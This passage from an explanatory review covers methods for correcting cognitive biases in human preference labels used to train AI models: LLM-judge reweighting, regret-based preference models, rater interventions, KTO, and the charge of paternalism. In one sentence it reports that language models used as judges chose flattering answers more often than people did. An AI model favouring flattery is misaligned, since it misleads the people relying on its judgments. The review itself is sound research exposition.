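Horter and colleagues also tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1, and all gave about the same result. Lowering a fixed β only scales up the scores, so the biased answer leads by 11 points at β = 0.1 instead of 1.1 points at β = 1. Random values of β also failed, because they were unrelated to which answers were biased.

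With reweighting, the right answer comes out ahead if its one label has more than three times the weight of each biased label. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this condition and put the right answer 2.6 points ahead. With five biased labels, the ratio must exceed five, so the method fails on more of the questions where the judge is unsure. This is consistent with the decline from 82.7% to 53.5%.

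The method also needs some raters to avoid the error. If every rater chose the biased answer, reweighting could at best ignore their labels, and there would be no unbiased labels to use instead. The method therefore cannot correct an error that everyone makes in every task, which is the worst case for a pooled prior.

### What the judge contributes

When the labels are evenly split, they contain no information about which answer is right, so the 82.7% in that case must come from the judge and the annotations that Horter and colleagues used to set it up. That figure is almost the same as the judge's own accuracy of 82.2% on separate questions. The model therefore seems to have learned the judge's assessments of bias, and it isn't clear that the human labels added anything. Training on the judge's choices alone would test whether they did.

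On some biases, the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias, about 580 in all, to find these biases and reverse the judge's ratings on them. They also chose k and θ by checking which values best separated right labels from biased ones. Someone therefore had to say what counts as an error, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests. But a few hundred such judgments were enough to reinterpret tens of thousands of comparisons, which is encouraging if people can agree on those judgments.

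Results depended on whether the judge could recognise a bias. On the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, reweighting beat ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points. On the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did no further damage. This holds relative to ordinary training, which left the model right only 1.8% of the time overall. On those four biases, the model would probably have done better with no training.

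They also tested a noisier judge by adding random errors to its ratings until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. On average, its correct ratings still separated the two kinds of label more strongly than its wrong ratings confused them. However, they recalculated the weights without retraining the model, and they tested only random errors. A judge that shares the raters' bias would be wrong in the same direction each time. If it gave D = 0.3 to biased answers and D = 0.5 to right ones, the reward model would score the biased answer 3.8 points higher even with evenly split labels, from which ordinary training would learn no preference.

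This could easily happen in practice. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used language models as judges, the models chose flattering answers more often than people did. In Horter and colleagues' main experiment, the judge and the model in training were also versions of the same pretrained model, so they would probably share biases if biases come largely from pretraining. Horter and colleagues reply that recognising a bias may be easier than avoiding it, and the results give this some support. Annotated examples can also expose a judge that is consistently wrong, but only if the annotators don't share its bias.

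The second dataset, BRU, had 205 questions on eight biases, but only 21 were in the final test. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, the judge, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. The reweighted model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% after ordinary training. It scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but in such a small test that difference could be chance. The method also raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-8B, on CogBias from 45.8% untrained to 60.0%.

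In all these tests, the model chose between options A and B, one of which was correct by construction, and the labels followed a fixed procedure. Raters who compare long chatbot answers make many kinds of error at once, and there is often no answer key.

### When the learner has misread a sensible choice

Some choices look like errors only because the learner has the wrong model of how people compare things. In the usual model, people shown two short clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape is penalised and nothing in the first clip is, so the clip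 of the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

They propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret. For a clip in which actions have predictable results,

regret = best total from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total from its end)

Suppose a traveller loses 1 point for each step until she reaches her goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away both have a partial return of −2. The steps towards it have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because she has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the path towards the goal, and the partial-return model predicts 50%.

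To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57% (average loss 0.57), compared with 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). The improvement is small, and with enough comparisons both the regret and partial return models led to nearly optimal play.

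In theory, unlimited comparisons are also enough to identify the best policies if they follow the regret model, but may not be if they follow partial return. For example, if each step earned 1 point instead of costing 1, partial return would predict the same choices between paths of equal length, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people's preferences follow regret but the learner assumes they follow partial return. In the traveller's case, the learner would infer that each step towards the goal is worth 2 points more than each step away, and so treat progress as something she values for its own sake. This does little harm as long as the learner uses these values in the same task, because they still favour the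 right steps. The main danger is a small estimation error that makes going round in a circle look worthwhile.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, so it doesn't help when someone underestimates how long a project will take and therefore judges a late start to be a good decision.

### Changing how people are asked

Researchers can try to make people's choices fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed some people each path's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate one of these numbers, and changed only the question for a third group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage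 choices based on partial return, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage choices based on regret.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices without and with the change.

| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training people, then using a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
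| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the number worked well, but it requires knowing the rewards that the learner is supposed to discover. Training also worked within the same game, though regret training had no effect when people moved to a new game, possibly because it had tired them. Rewording the question is the easiest change, but it moved people only towards partial return, which already described their preferences less well than regret did.

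The samples were small. Except in the first experiment, each condition had nine or ten people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor understanding or attention. Training people on partial return made their choices match it more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices often led to poor play, apparently because the comparisons left out some informative kinds of path.

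None of these changes targeted a bias such as loss aversion, though the same methods might help with one. The changes do show that raters' answers depend on the question they are asked. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that developers who collect human comparisons are running a survey and should meet the standards of survey research. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, not an experiment. They point out that companies tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, then filter out or merge their disagreements. Such instructions could correct an error that raters share, or replace the raters' values with the company's. They also find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate this.

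Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, which changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so averaging would not have removed it. But filtering for consistency can't remove raters who make the same mistake every time.

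### A bias built into the training

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, put a human bias to use instead of trying to remove it. Their method, named after Kahneman and Tversky, trains a chatbot on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. It borrows the idea from prospect theory that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and become less sensitive to differences further from that point. Each answer has the value

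- w_good × logistic(β(r − z)) if people marked it as good
- w_bad × logistic(β(z − r)) if they marked it as bad

where r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began (the logarithm of the ratio), and z is a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall. Training maximises the total value. Here β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and making w_bad larger than w_good produces loss aversion.

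Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Starting from the same model and data, KTO scored 53.5% on a test of school mathematics and DPO scored 40.0%. The flattening of KTO's curve helped, since replacing the curve with a straight line cut the mathematics score to 42.0% and cut the score on a set of harder reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. KTO weights good and bad answers equally by default. Imitating human loss aversion, by making bad answers count twice as much as good ones, lowered the two scores to 47.0% and 30.5%.

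The flattening may help partly because an answer far from the reference point has almost no effect on training. If people mark an answer as good but the model still gives it a very low probability, the label may be a slip, and KTO largely ignores it. Errors that raters share are not filtered out this way, because they agree with the other labels and are easy to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that KTO shifts the model towards the majority's choice when people disagree about two answers and the weights are equal. They present this as an advantage over DPO, which can favour the minority's choice if the original model strongly preferred it. In Horter and colleagues' labels, however, the majority's choice is the biased answer. KTO uses a human bias to improve training, but it cannot detect bias in the people who marked the answers.

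### The charge of paternalism

Reweighting relies on a language model to judge that some people's choices don't reflect what they wanted. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who are short of time, but that this doesn't justify a machine copying them, especially when people may then accept its advice without much question.

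The reply is convincing for errors like the conjunction fallacy, where one answer is provably wrong. It is weaker for loss aversion, which the CogBias questions also cover, because psychological research can show that a pattern is common without showing that it is a mistake. We can't tell from someone's choices whether she exaggerates losses or really minds them that much, but the method would give her label a low weight either way.

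Ordinary training isn't neutral either. In the main experiment, the majority view made up 75% of the labels, but the trained model followed it about 98% of the time, so it almost never followed the other quarter of the labels. Developers have to decide how much each label counts under any method, and weighting all labels equally is one such decision.

Developers could use the judge less paternalistically by sending suspicious comparisons back to the raters with an explanation and letting them change their minds, as Nielsen and Rehbeck let people do with lottery choices. If raters kept their choice after seeing the explanation, developers would have a reason to restore that comparison's full weight.
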